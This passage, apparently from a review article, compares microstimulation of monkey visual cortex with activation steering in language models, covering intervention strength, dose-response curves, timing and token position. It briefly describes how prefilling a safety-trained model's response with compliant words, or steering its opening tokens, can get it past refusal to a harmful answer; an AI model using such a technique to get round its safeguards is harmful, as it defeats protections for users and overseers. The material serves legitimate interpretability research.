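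The method also still uses tuning. Before simulating any current, the researchers ranked the image sequences by how steeply and reliably they changed the site's response. The simulation adds a guess about the readout, that the monkey compares images the way the network does. If the monkey relied on only some of the neurons in this region, as monkeys S and T seem to have done in MT, this kind of simulation would wrongly predict effects at sites the monkey ignores.

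### Detection and steering in language models

Language model researchers have found the same gap between information and influence. In comparisons by Nguyen and colleagues and by Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, choosing layers by class separation, or attention heads for verse by probe accuracy, worked barely better than choosing at random.

Even evidence from one kind of intervention may not apply to another. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues studied methods for editing a fact in a model, such as the city where a landmark stands, by changing the weights in one layer. Researchers had used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to help choose the layer. In causal tracing, they add noise to the landmark's name so that the model can no longer give the right city, then restore the original activations in one layer at a time. The layer where this best recovers the answer is supposed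 to be where the model stores the fact.

Hase and colleagues edited many facts at different layers and compared the results with the tracing. How strongly tracing pointed to a layer for a particular fact barely predicted how well an edit there worked. Some layers were better to edit than others, regardless of the tracing results. Tracing tests whether restoring the old information at a layer is enough to recover the old answer, but an edit has to insert new information that later layers will use. An edit can do this at a layer that had little to do with the original fact.

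AxBench, a benchmark published in 2025, tests the same methods on detecting a concept in a text and on steering a model to write about it. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection, doing about as well as the difference between average activations on texts with and without the concept. But the directions learned by the probes were much worse than that difference when used as steering vectors.

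The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best one to add when intervening. Suppose an activation has two entries, $a = c + n$ and $b = n$, where $c$ is +1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, and $n$ is unrelated variation between texts. A probe can recover $c$ perfectly as $a - b$, so its direction, scaled to length one, is $(0.71, -0.71)$. The class averages differ only in $a$, so the difference between them, also scaled to length one, is $(1, 0)$. If later layers use only $a$, adding the probe's direction has 71% of the effect of adding the difference between averages. It also lowers $b$, which may matter for something else. If later layers compute $a - b$, the probe's direction has 141% of the effect and is the better choice. We can't tell from the texts used to train the probe which of these the model does.

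Dana Arad and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 2025 for sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few features from a large learned set. They gave each feature an input score, for how well it reflects the text that activates it, and an output score, for how strongly turning it up promotes related words in the model's output. Few features scored highly on both. Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it, which favors features with high input scores. When Arad and colleagues excluded features with low output scores, steering became two to three times as effective.

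### Estimating the weights directly

In both fields, tuning predicts the effect of an intervention when the system relies on the signal the researcher measured and the intervention can change that signal without disturbing much else. Coarse depth judgments in MT and visual heading judgments in MSTd met both conditions fairly well. Fine depth judgments did not rely on the measured signal, and for vestibular heading judgments, the intervention could not change the signal without disturbing much else.

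A neuroscientist usually has to stimulate to find out whether the first condition holds, because the weights $w_j$ are spread over connections that nobody can measure in a working brain. In a language model, the gradient used in attribution patching provides them for any one prompt. If $Q$ is the log-odds of one answer over another and $h$ is the activation at a site, the gradient is $g = \partial Q/\partial h$, and a small steering vector changes the log-odds by approximately

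$$\Delta Q \approx \alpha\, g^\top v$$

A researcher can measure, at the same site, how well $v$ separates two classes of text and how strongly the model's answer responds to $v$. The estimate of that response may fail when the change is large, as in attribution patching.

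## How strong should the intervention be?

The gradient predicts the effect of a small intervention, but researchers often need a large one. In both brains and language models, a stronger intervention has more influence only up to a point. Beyond it, the monkey or the model gets worse at the task in general, and the influence on the intended choice can disappear. To find that point, researchers have to measure a dose-response curve, which plots the intervention's effect against its strength.

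### Current and pulse frequency

An experimenter can strengthen microstimulation by raising the current in each pulse or by giving more pulses per second. In 1993, Chieko Murasugi, Daniel Salzman and William Newsome varied both in the random-dot task, using currents from 2.5 to 80 µA and frequencies from 12.5 to 500 pulses per second.

Current and frequency affected the psychometric function differently. At a low current, raising the frequency tended to increase the bias toward the neurons' preferred direction without changing the slope much. Raising the current far enough flattened the curve, and at 80 µA it led to a loss of bias and poorer overall performance. Cicmil and Krug take this to mean that such a strong current adds noise to MT and may spread beyond the chosen site.

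Later experimenters chose their currents with this result in mind. DeAngelis and Newsome used 20 µA, well below the levels that had flattened the slope. But some added noise may be unavoidable. In *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014) found that current acted like added motion plus a small increase in sensory noise, in a task that also tested monkeys' confidence.

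Equivalent coherence can hide this noise. Suppose a weak and a strong current each have the same effect as 10% added coherence, but the strong one also adds enough noise to cut the slope from 0.1 to 0.02. With these invented numbers, the logistic model gives the following shares of choices for the preferred direction:

| Coherence | No current | Weak current | Strong current |
|---|---|---|---|
| +30% | 95% | 98% | 69% |
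| 0% | 50% | 73% | 55% |
| −30% | 5% | 12% | 40% |

Both currents move the midpoint of the curve by 10 points, but the strong current barely changes choices at zero coherence and makes the monkey wrong far more often when the motion is clear. A researcher who reported only equivalent coherence would call the two currents equally effective, so a dose-response curve for microstimulation has to show the slope as well as the shift.

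### Why more current can have less influence

A stronger current excites more neurons, but the bias depends on the difference between the activity it adds to neurons that favor one answer and to neurons that favor the other. Suppose a weak current adds 10 spikes per second to neurons that prefer upward motion and 1 to neurons that prefer downward motion, for a difference of 9. A strong current that reaches several columns might add 40 and 38. It adds about seven times as many spikes, but the difference is only 2. The added spikes also vary from trial to trial, which makes the decision noisier.

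The layout of MT makes this likely. A 10 µA current reaches an estimated 85 micrometers. If reach grows with the square root of the current, a common approximation, 80 µA would reach about 240 micrometers, which is almost the distance between the two MT sites where current biased choices in opposite directions.

People can describe a similar effect when doctors stimulate their visual cortex. They usually see one spot of light when current passes through an electrode on the surface of primary visual cortex. Cicmil and Krug report that a current well above the minimum sometimes produces a second spot, mirrored across the horizontal midline of the visual field. One interpretation is that the current has reached a neighboring region of cortex that represents the other half of the field.

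Current also inhibits neurons. In *Responses of Cortical Neurons to Intracortical Microstimulation in Awake Primates*, Yun, Mishler and colleagues (2023) delivered single pulses of 5 to 50 µA to the motor cortex of three macaques. The pulses evoked spikes within 12 milliseconds, typically followed by up to 150 milliseconds of inhibition. Higher currents made a spike more likely but also prolonged the inhibition. At the 200 pulses per second common in MT experiments, 30 pulses could fall within the inhibition from the first. The effects of single pulses may not simply add up in a train, but we still can't assume that doubling the current doubles the neurons' output.

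*Amplitude- and frequency-dependent activation of layer II/III neurons by intracortical microstimulation* (Wu, Ardeshirpour and colleagues, 2023) reports that responses in the upper layers of cortex grew in proportion to the current until they leveled off, but did not vary linearly with pulse frequency. More pulses per second can even reduce activity. *Spatio-temporal characteristics of population responses evoked by microstimulation in the barrel cortex* (Margalit and Slovin, 2018) reports that, in the part of rats' cortex that responds to their whiskers, high-frequency pulse trains produced a weaker sustained response over a smaller area than lower-frequency trains of the same duration.

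This is compatible with the larger bias that Murasugi and colleagues saw at higher frequencies. The rats were anesthetized, and the experiment measured activity across the whole region, whereas a bias depends on which neurons are active. A smaller response confined to the right column could influence a decision more than a larger one spread over many columns.

### Why a coefficient means little by itself

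A steering vector doesn't spread through tissue, but its strength has to be judged relative to the length of the activation it changes. If $v$ has length one and is at right angles to the activation $h$, adding $\alpha v$ turns the activation by an angle

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\alpha}{|h|}$$

where $|h|$ is the length of $h$. The ratio $\alpha/|h|$ is the relative strength of the intervention.

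| Length of activation | $\alpha$ | Relative strength | Angle turned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 | 11.3° |
| 200 | 10 | 0.05 | 2.9° |
| 200 | 40 | 0.20 | 11.3° |
| 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 45° |
| 50 | 200 | 4.00 | 76° |

The angle matters because most transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention or feed-forward component uses it. After rescaling, a push of 10 is about a quarter as large on a stream of length 200 as on one of length 50. If $v$ is not at right angles to $h$, part of the push lengthens or shortens the stream instead of turning it. With 60° between them, the push in the top row would turn the stream by 9.0° instead of 11.3°.

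In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Alex Turner found that the norm of GPT-2-XL's residual stream grows by an average of about 4.5% per layer. At that rate, the norm at layer 24 is 2.2 times the norm at layer 6, so a unit vector added with the same coefficient $\alpha$ is less than half as strong relative to the residual stream. A researcher who keeps $\alpha$ fixed across layers might mistake this weaker intervention for evidence that layer 24 has less influence on the behavior.

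Using the raw difference between average activations, without scaling it to length one, partly solves this problem, because the difference usually grows with depth too. But its length also depends on how the researcher computed it. Bigelow and colleagues computed steering vectors from prompts with different numbers of example questions, and found that the vector became much longer once the prompts contained a single example. When they scaled the vectors to the same length, those computed with examples had weaker effects than the one computed without. A researcher who compared the raw vectors at $\alpha = 1$ would be comparing different strengths as well as different directions.

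A fair comparison of layers therefore needs a matched relative strength or, better, a full dose-response curve at each layer. Matching takes fewer tests but can still mislead. Suppose one layer works best at a relative strength of 0.1 and another at 0.3. Testing both at either of those strengths favors the layer that works best there, while full curves would show how well each layer can do at its own best strength.

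### A predicted curve for steering

Bigelow and colleagues derived the shape of the dose-response curve from an assumption about how a model represents a concept. They assumed that the log-odds of the concept are a weighted sum of the entries of the activation, $Q = w^\top h + c$, where $w$ holds the weights and $c$ is a constant. Adding $m$ times a steering vector $d$ then gives

$$Q' = w^\top(h + m d) + c = Q + m\,w^\top d$$

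Each unit of strength adds the same amount to the log-odds, whatever the prompt. The probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, so the same increase in strength changes it a lot in the middle of the curve and only a little at either end.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model starts with log-odds of −4 for answering like a narcissist, each unit of steering adds 2, and $N$ example answers in the prompt add $\sqrt{N}$.

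| Steering strength $m$ | Log-odds without examples | Probability without examples | Examples needed to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | 0.2% | 36 |
| 0 | −4 | 1.8% | 16 |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 88% | 0 |

Without examples in the prompt, increasing $m$ from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 10 percentage points, and increasing it from 1 to 2 raises it by another 38. A researcher who tried only $m = 1$ might think the vector was weak. With nine examples, the same step from 0 to 1 would raise the probability from 27% to 73%. The measured effect of a given strength depends heavily on how close the model already was to changing its answer, so log-odds are a better scale for comparing effects across prompts.

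To test the prediction, Bigelow and colleagues combined 33 steering strengths between −10 and 10 with 25 numbers of examples from 0 to 128. For each combination, they averaged the model's probabilities over 100 prompts. They then fitted four constants for each model and dataset, using the 725 averages from 29 of the strengths.

The predictions for strengths left out of the fit correlated with the actual probabilities at 0.98 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.97 in Gemma-2-9B, close to the result for Llama-3.1-8B. The correlation was also 0.98 in Llama-3.1-70B, which is nearly nine times as large as Llama-3.1-8B. It was lower, at 0.87, for traits that the model already tended to express, such as an interest in science.

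These figures somewhat overstate how well the equation predicts. Each test left out about three neighboring strengths, so the equation mostly interpolated between strengths it had already been fitted to. Many of the averages also lay on a plateau near 100%, which other rising curves would fit too. A harder test was to predict how many examples it takes, at each steering strength, for the persona's answer to become the more likely one. The correlation on that test was 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma, and 0.91 in Qwen.

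The equation also holds only within a limited range of strengths, and the researchers restricted their main analysis to strengths at which the effect was still rising steadily. In Llama-3.1-8B, this range was −3 to 3 for psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and −1.5 to 1.5 for two forms of moral nihilism. Outside this range, the share of answers matching the persona fell toward 50%, even when the model had seen enough examples that it would otherwise have matched the persona almost every time. The strength at which this happened varied between traits and was highest for narcissism, the trait on which weak steering had the least effect.

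The fall to 50% resembles the loss of directional bias at 80 µA, but it could happen in two ways. The model might be equally likely to answer "Yes" or "No" to every statement. Or it might give every statement the same answer, which would also match the persona half the time because "Yes" was the matching answer for half the statements.

The geometry of steering makes the second possibility plausible. At a relative strength of 4, the activation has turned 76° toward the steering vector. As the strength increases further, the rescaled activation approaches the same vector whatever the prompt was, so later layers receive less and less information about the question. The log-odds cannot keep rising linearly, because the input to those layers hardly changes with strength. Telling the two possibilities apart would require reporting results for the "Yes" and "No" statements separately.

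### Setting the strength for each input

A strength that suits most inputs may be too weak for some and too strong for others. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) tried to find the right strength for each input from how later layers respond to a change in the activation.

In one experiment, researchers turned an activation toward a steering vector in small steps, keeping its length constant, and ran each version through the next few layers. At each angle, they measured how fast the output of those layers changed. Where the output changes slowly, the layers bring nearby activations closer together. The researchers call such a region a basin. Two basins have a barrier between them, where a small turn changes the output a lot.

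On this account, a weak push has little effect because later layers largely correct it. A stronger push carries the activation over the barrier into another basin, and a push that is too strong overshoots that basin. The dose-response curve for a single input should therefore have a sharp step. If the step comes at a different strength for each input, the average over many inputs can still look smooth, as it does in the data from Bigelow and colleagues.

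Finlayson and colleagues tested this by steering Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese at layer 16. Their steering vector was the difference between the average activations on Chinese and English Wikipedia articles. They counted how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese and how often it clearly belonged to another language. The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to either.

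They compared four ways of setting the strength. The simplest was to add the vector once, without tuning. For the second, they tuned a single strength on 1,000 activations from English Wikipedia. The basin method turned each activation to the lowest point of the next basin in the direction of the steering vector, up to a maximum strength. It left the activation alone if the only other basin lay in the opposite direction, which often meant that the model was already writing Chinese. Finally, they tried many strengths on each test input and kept the best, which gives an upper bound. They used 10,000 tokens from Wikipedia and 10,000 from other web pages:

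| How the strength was set | Wikipedia: Chinese | Wikipedia: other language | Other web pages: Chinese | Other web pages: other language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added once | 59.2% | 17.2% | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One tuned strength | 68.1% | 11.2% | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| Basin method | 69.1% | 10.6% | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| Best strength for each input | 79.1% | 4.4% | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The last row shows how much worse the results are when every input gets the same strength. On Wikipedia, choosing the best strength for each input cut the failure rate from 11.2% to 4.4%. Most of the remaining failures occurred where the model was partway through an English word and completed it whatever the strength.

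The basin method achieved only part of this improvement. Compared with the tuned strength, it produced 19% fewer tokens in other languages (1.6 percentage points) and 4% more Chinese tokens (3.1 points) on web pages other than Wikipedia. It closed 37% of the gap in failures between the tuned strength and the upper bound on those pages, but only 9% on Wikipedia. Tuning a single strength had already produced most of the gain over adding the vector once.

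The better result on unfamiliar text is encouraging, because a strength tuned on one kind of text may not suit another. But the comparison did not include rotating every activation by the same tuned angle, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from finding the basins and how much from allowing for differences in length between activations. The method also takes more computation, because the model must process many versions of each activation to find the lowest point.

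### Fluency, general ability and the effective range

A count of Chinese tokens doesn't show whether the Chinese makes sense. A model that repeated one Chinese character forever would get a perfect score. Nina Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that very large steering strengths make text incoherent, so a dose-response curve for the intended behavior needs at least one companion curve, for fluency or for performance on unrelated tasks.

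Steering can reduce a model's general ability because researchers usually add the steering vector whatever the prompt is about. On a chemistry question, a vector for politeness doesn't help, and it disturbs activations that the answer depends on. This disturbance may be too small to matter at low strength, but it grows as the strength increases.

In 2024, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic measured how steering strength affects accuracy in Claude 3 Sonnet. They turned each of 29 features related to social biases up or down while the model took two tests, one of general knowledge and one on medical research. Accuracy stayed close to normal for steering factors between about −5 and 5. Outside that range it fell, in some cases so far that the model became unusable.

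A researcher can define an intervention's effective range as running from the smallest strength that produces the intended effect to the largest that keeps fluency and general ability within a tolerance chosen beforehand. Suppose the intended behavior appears in 10%, 45%, 80% and 85% of responses at relative strengths of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, while accuracy on an unrelated test is 70%, 70%, 69% and 62%. If the researcher requires the behavior in at least 40% of responses and accepts a loss of up to two points of accuracy, the range runs from 0.1 to 0.2. The behavior is most common at 0.3, but accuracy there is eight points lower than with no intervention.

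In MT, the corresponding range covers currents that shift the psychometric function without flattening it by more than a set tolerance. The researcher should check that the whole confidence interval for the slope lies within that tolerance. A statistically insignificant change in slope isn't enough, because an experiment with few trials could miss a large loss of sensitivity.

AxBench, the detection and steering benchmark mentioned earlier, combines the curves into one number. Another language model rates each steered response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean, which is 3 divided by the sum of the three reciprocals, or zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, while 2, 2 and 0 give 0, even though their ordinary average is 1.3. A strength therefore gets no credit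 for responses that express the concept but are incoherent.

A single score makes it easy to choose a strength automatically, but a low score can mean either that the intervention is too weak to express the concept and should be strengthened, or that it is ruining the text and should be weakened. Separate curves for concept expression and text quality distinguish these cases. They also let a researcher choose the weakest strength that works, or keep the intervention no larger than the differences that ordinary prompts produce.

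## When, or at which token, does an intervention take effect?

An intervention at a good site and a suitable strength can still fail if it comes at the wrong time. The clearest evidence comes from stimulating face-selective sites in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. The same current biased the monkeys' judgments when applied in one 50 ms window but had no detectable effect when applied in the window before it.

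### Three windows after an image appears

In the face task, a monkey saw a noisy image for 54 ms and then looked at one of two targets to report whether it showed a face. Afraz, Kiani and Esteky (2006), in *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization*, applied 50 µA at 200 pulses per second for 50 ms, which is about ten pulses. The current started 0, 50 or 100 ms after the image appeared, and trials with each timing came in random order along with trials without current. The researchers then estimated a separate shift of the psychometric function for each window. Across all 86 stimulated sites, including 55 that were not face-selective, they compared these shifts with how well the neurons distinguished faces from other images:

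| Window after image onset | Normal activity at that time | Correlation between face selectivity and shift toward "face" |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 ms | No response to the image yet | 0.15 (not significant) |
| 50–100 ms | First response | 0.64 |
| 100–150 ms | Later response | 0.54 |

The electrode and the current were the same in all three windows, so neither a badly chosen site nor a weak current can explain why stimulation had no effect in the first. Perhaps later areas were not yet using the activity of these neurons, or the early pulses may have left the neurons inhibited just as the image's signal arrived, canceling some of the stimulation's effect. The second explanation is possible because Yun and colleagues measured inhibition lasting up to 150 ms after a single pulse in motor cortex. We can't distinguish between the two explanations from the choices alone.

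The effective window also varied between sites. Current had a significant effect in both later windows at one of two example sites, but only between 50 and 100 ms at the other. Testing only the last window would have missed the effect at the second site.

### Gating and memory in MT

In *Temporal gating of neural signals during performance of a visual discrimination task*, Seidemann, Zohary and Newsome (1998) stimulated MT at various times during a direction task in which monkeys had to wait before answering. The current's influence on choices rose when the visual stimulus appeared and fell after it disappeared, typically more slowly than it rose. The researchers call this gating, meaning control over whether activity in one area affects later stages. They concluded that the gating happens mostly downstream of MT, and found that training could change how effective it was.

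In the weighted-sum model of the readout, gating makes the weights depend on time. If current adds $\Delta r_j(t)$ spikes per second at site $j$, the log-odds change by

$$\Delta Q = \sum_t w_j(t)\,\Delta r_j(t)$$

where the sum runs over short time steps and $w_j(t)$ is the weight the readout gives the site at time $t$. Before the dots appear, $w_j(t)$ may be close to zero at a site that has a large weight half a second later. An animal benefits from such a gate because activity in MT before or after the dots tells it nothing about the answer.

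The gate may close differently in different tasks. Cicmil and Krug describe a 2001 experiment by Bisley and colleagues in which a monkey saw a sample of moving dots, waited, saw a second set of dots, and pressed one of two buttons to report whether the directions matched. The researchers stimulated MT at 80 µA and 200 pulses per second for 500 ms. When they stimulated during the sample, the monkey tended to choose as though the sample had moved in the neurons' preferred direction. Stimulating neurons during the delay made performance worse when those neurons preferred the direction opposite to the sample's.

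An effect during the delay seems to conflict with a gate that closes after the dots disappear. The tasks may explain the difference, because a monkey judging direction can decide while the dots are visible and then remember only its answer, whereas a monkey comparing two directions has to remember the first one. Some of the disruption during the delay could also come from the current, since 80 µA is probably strong enough to add noise in MT, but noise would not explain the directional bias during the sample.

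Stimulation can also improve detection when it comes before the stimulus. *Microstimulation of visual area V4 improves visual stimulus detection* reports that monkeys detected a target better after current was applied to V4, and that the benefit depended on the interval between the current and the target. The paper interprets this as an effect of attention, with the current preparing the visual system for the target. Earlier V4 experiments had mixed results. In one, a 40 µA current throughout a 1.5-second stimulus biased depth judgments, while in another, three or four pulses of about 25 µA had no effect. These experiments differed in task, current strength and duration as well as timing, so timing alone can't explain the different results.

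### How long a brief current acts

The effects of a 50 ms current can outlast the current itself. Masse (2008), in *How neural activity underlies visual motion perception*, measured how long they last by comparing a brief current in MT with brief visual motion. Two monkeys watched random dots and released a lever when they detected a 33 ms burst of coherent motion, which came at an unpredictable time. They detected about half of these bursts. On some trials, a weak probe of either 33 ms of current (median 12 µA) or 33 ms of faint motion preceded the burst. The monkeys detected either kind of probe alone only about 5% of the time.

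Both probes made the burst easier to detect if they came shortly before it. Over 53 experiments, the benefit of the visual probe decayed with a time constant of 62 ms, compared with 171 ms for the current. Assuming exponential decay, the visual probe retained $e^{-100/62} = 20\%$ of its initial effect after 100 ms, and the current retained $e^{-100/171} = 56\%$. The estimate for the current was uncertain by about 90 ms in either direction, but a comparison without fitted curves gave a similar result. At gaps of 50 to 100 ms, the current had on average 68% of its effect at the shortest gaps, and the visual probe had 35%. The current also had a weaker effect than the visual probe at short gaps.

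MT responded more strongly to the burst only when the visual probe came immediately before it. The longer benefit therefore probably came from later stages adding up MT activity over time. Masse could not record during stimulation, so it is unclear why current acted for longer than motion did.

If current acts for as long in inferior temporal cortex as it does in MT, the effect of stimulation in the earliest window of the face experiment should have overlapped with the response to the image. Stimulation in that window had no effect, and gating or inhibition would then be a more likely explanation than an effect that had worn off. In Masse's task, the burst could come at any moment, so a monkey had to keep using MT activity throughout the trial. In the face task, the image's appearance marked when the useful activity would begin.

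Duration matters too, because the current's effect can add up over the course of a decision. In the diffusion model, current in MT moved monkey B's running total 36% of the distance to the bound over 280 ms. At the same rate, 33 ms of current would move it only 4% of the distance, if the effect ended with the last pulse. But longer interventions don't always have more influence. When researchers silenced MT neurons with light, choices were largely unaffected if the dots and the suppression lasted longer than 350 ms.

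### What token position means

In a language model, a researcher chooses token positions instead of milliseconds and adds $\alpha v$ at every position in a set $P$. This set might cover every prompt token, only the last prompt token, only the first generated token, or every generated token.

Suppose a model has 32 layers and its prompt has 10 tokens, and a researcher adds the vector $v$ after layer 15 at position 10. Layers 16 to 32 at that position process the changed activation and produce the probabilities for the first generated token, which then occupies position 11. The residual stream at position 11 starts from the new token's embedding, so it doesn't contain the added vector, but in layers 16 to 32 attention can bring in information from the changed activations at position 10. The activations in layers 1 to 15 at position 11 differ from those in an unsteered run only if the intervention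 changed which token the model generated.

A change at one position influences later text both through attention to that position and through the words it causes the model to write. Adding the vector at every generated position also directly influences the model each time it chooses another word.

| Where the researcher adds $v$ | Effect on the first generated token | Effect on later generated tokens |
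|---|---|---|
| One early prompt token | Through attention | Through attention and the text |
| Last prompt token | Direct | Through attention and the text |
| First generated token only | None | Direct on the second token, then through attention and the text |
| Every generated token | None | Direct on each one, as well as through attention and the text |

The "None" entries are easy to overlook. The model computes its first output token from the activation at the last prompt token, so steering only at generated positions can't change a one-word answer such as "Yes" or "No". To change such an answer, the researcher has to include the last prompt token in $P$, and should say so, because "steering during generation" could mean steering with or without that token.

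Published methods add vectors at different token positions. Turner and colleagues added theirs at the first few positions of the prompt, so the vectors could influence the continuation only through attention to those positions or through text already generated. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues added vectors at every position after the user's prompt. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, who chose attention heads for behaviors spread over a long response, computed a separate vector for each position of the prompt and added it at that same position. Reproducing any of these interventions requires knowing the token positions as well as the layer and coefficient.

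### Attention or text?

The influence of a change at one token position through attention depends on the weight it receives from later tokens. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far, the changed token contributes 5% of what the head passes on when there are 20 tokens, and 0.5% when there are 200. Real heads often concentrate on a few tokens, so a change at one of those tokens can keep its influence over a long distance, while a change at another token may have almost none.

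The effect through the text can be large even if attention contributes nothing. In 2024, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that starting a safety-trained model's response with a few compliant words, without directly changing its activations, could lead it to give a harmful answer it would otherwise have refused. A steering vector that affects only the opening words could have the same result, because the model then continues from what it has written.

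A researcher can measure the two effects separately by combining activations and text from different runs. Suppose steering at the last prompt token makes a model open its response with a line of verse instead of prose. The researcher can keep the steered activation but make the model continue from the prose line, or restore the original activation and make it continue from the verse line. Here are some invented results, showing how often the rest of the response is in verse:

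| | Continues from the prose line | Continues from the verse line |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation at the last prompt token | 2% | 70% |
| Steered activation at the last prompt token | 10% | 80% |

In this example, changing the opening line raises the share of verse by 68 to 70 percentage points, while steering without changing the text raises it by only 8 to 10. Shih and colleagues tested the fixed-text half of this comparison. They flipped a bit in a model's activations but not in the written text, and still found an effect.

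### Where to read the vector

A researcher can read the activations used to build $v$ at one position and add $v$ at another. In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only the reading position. They built vectors that made three models mention a chosen thing (such as dogs), adopt a style, refuse requests, or give nonsensical answers. They always added the vector during generation, not while the model processed the prompt.

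For an emoji-heavy style, one source text contained the instruction to use emojis and a question. Another also included an answer full of emojis, and a third contained only the answer. The researchers read either the last token of each text or the average over all its tokens. A steered response counted as a success if another language model judged that it showed the intended behavior and was still readable. These are the average success rates across models, behaviors and ways of building the vector:

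| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

The highest average came from vectors taken at the last token before the response, where the model has processed the instruction but not yet followed it. Ye and colleagues call this point an execution boundary, and argue that useful vectors capture what the model is about to do rather than what it has already written. Texts that visibly show the behavior were therefore not always the best source of vectors.

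The first column supports this fairly directly. When the researchers read the last token of the prompt plus a completed answer, instead of the last token of the prompt alone, the success rate roughly halved. But the last token of an answer could be a poor source for a different reason, because the model may also be preparing to stop there. The ranking also varied between models. In Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over the prompt and answer worked slightly better than reading the prompt's last token (52.7% against 50.6%).

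Ye and colleagues used 16 tasks with short answers, such as giving the antonym of a word, to separate preparing a behavior from continuing it. Once a model has answered "small" to "big", it has finished the task, whereas an answer written in emojis usually needs more emojis. Vectors from the last token before the answer worked much better than vectors averaged over texts that included the answer. However, the texts without the answer also contained instructions, worked examples or both, while the completed texts contained only the word and its antonym. The two kinds of vector therefore differed in context and extraction method as well as timing.

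If the boundary account is right, vectors from completed answers should work partly because the model was still preparing its next words while writing those answers. Ye and colleagues tested this by removing the boundary direction from vectors averaged over the prompt and answer. The success rate fell from 52.1% to 30.5% in Gemma-2-9B, from 23.1% to 14.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 52.7% to 33.4% in Qwen. Each model kept more than half of its original success rate, so the boundary direction accounts for only part of these vectors' effect. Removing an unrelated direction of similar size would help show how much of the drop was specific to the boundary direction.

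A boundary activation also contains information about the question and the sentence the model is completing. For example, a source text about dogs might end with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my", after instructions and examples that make "dog" the likely next word. Ye and colleagues read the activation at "my", then ran the final question and unfinished sentence without the earlier material and subtracted the activation at the same word. Compared with subtracting activations from ordinary examples without the target behavior, this "tail subtraction" raised the success rate of averaged vectors from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 35% to 55% in Llama, and from 58% to 73% in Qwen.

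These are the best success rates from a search over layers and strengths, so a vector with settings fixed in advance would probably do worse. But vectors from the last prompt token still beat those averaged over answers alone when the researchers chose the settings on one set of questions and tested them on another. None of these comparisons shows where to add a vector. A vector read at the last prompt token might work best when added there, at every generated token, or somewhere else.

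### One push or many?

To find out, a researcher would keep $v$ and the layer fixed and change only $P$. Using the same $\alpha$ throughout would not make the interventions equally strong, because steering at 200 generated tokens adds the vector 200 times, while steering at the last prompt token adds it once. Later tokens can attend to many changed positions and also have the vector added to them directly, although these additions don't accumulate in a single residual stream as they can when a researcher steers several layers at one position.

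Each choice of $P$ needs its own dose-response curve, as in a comparison of layers. Continued steering should help most when the behavior has to appear throughout the response, as with verse, but it also disturbs tokens unrelated to the behavior, such as the digits in a calculation. Steering only once doesn't directly change those later tokens, but the text that follows may move the model back toward its usual behavior. Continued steering doesn't guarantee a lasting effect either, since models sometimes return to their usual behavior partway through a steered response.

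If a behavior depends mainly on the opening words, as a refusal often does, most of the later steering may be unnecessary. A researcher could test this by steering the last prompt token and the first 5, 10 or 20 generated tokens, then stopping. Keeping the opening text the same while varying how long the steering lasts would show whether continued steering has an effect beyond that of the words it has already produced.

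### Two orderings instead of one clock

Activity in every brain area is ordered by time. Stimulating MT can affect other areas a little later, and those areas can then send signals back to MT. A transformer has two separate orderings, layer depth and token position. A change after layer 15 can't affect layer 10 at the same position, and can affect layer 10 at a later position only by changing the text the model generates.

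Time in a trial does not correspond to token position in every experiment. In the face task, the monkey saw one brief image, and the time since it appeared mostly reflected how far processing had advanced. The closest equivalent in a model is layer depth. Applying current before the image's signal arrives is a little like steering at a layer where the model has not yet computed the relevant property. In the memory task, the sample, the delay and the second stimulus formed a sequence, so they correspond better to token positions.

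A model also has no counterpart to the decay that Masse measured. In a standard transformer, the activations at earlier positions stay available without fading while those tokens remain in the context. A changed activation may lose influence as later tokens attend to it less, but a token 1,000 positions later can still attend to it at full strength.

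## How far does an intervention spread from its site?

Researchers identify an intervention by its site, such as an electrode position in MT or layer 16 of a model, but in both systems the intervention changes activity well beyond that site. Current excites distant neurons through fibers that pass near the electrode. A steering vector affects every later layer and, through attention, can influence every later token. Many of these distant changes don't affect the behavior the researcher measures, so an intervention can look precise even when it spreads widely.

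### The classical estimate

In 1968, Stoney, Thompson and Asanuma measured how much current it took to make a single neuron in a cat's motor cortex fire when the electrode was at different distances from it. The threshold rose with the square of the distance, so a current $I$ excites a neuron up to a distance of

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{I}{K}}$$

where $K$ measures how hard the neuron is to excite. A rough physical argument gives the same rule. In uniform tissue, the electric field around a small electrode is proportional to $I/r^2$. If a neuron fires when the field reaches a fixed level, a neuron twice as far away needs four times the current.

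For a typical neuron in these experiments, $K$ was about 1,300 µA/mm². With this value, 10 µA reaches 0.09 mm and 80 µA reaches 0.25 mm, which is about 23 times the volume. But $K$ differs greatly between neurons. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* (Ruszala, Mazurek and Schieber, 2023) cites an early estimate that one 40 µA pulse directly excites cell bodies up to 0.4 mm away, which implies a $K$ of 250 µA/mm². For thin fibers without an insulating sheath, estimates of $K$ exceed 20,000 µA/mm².

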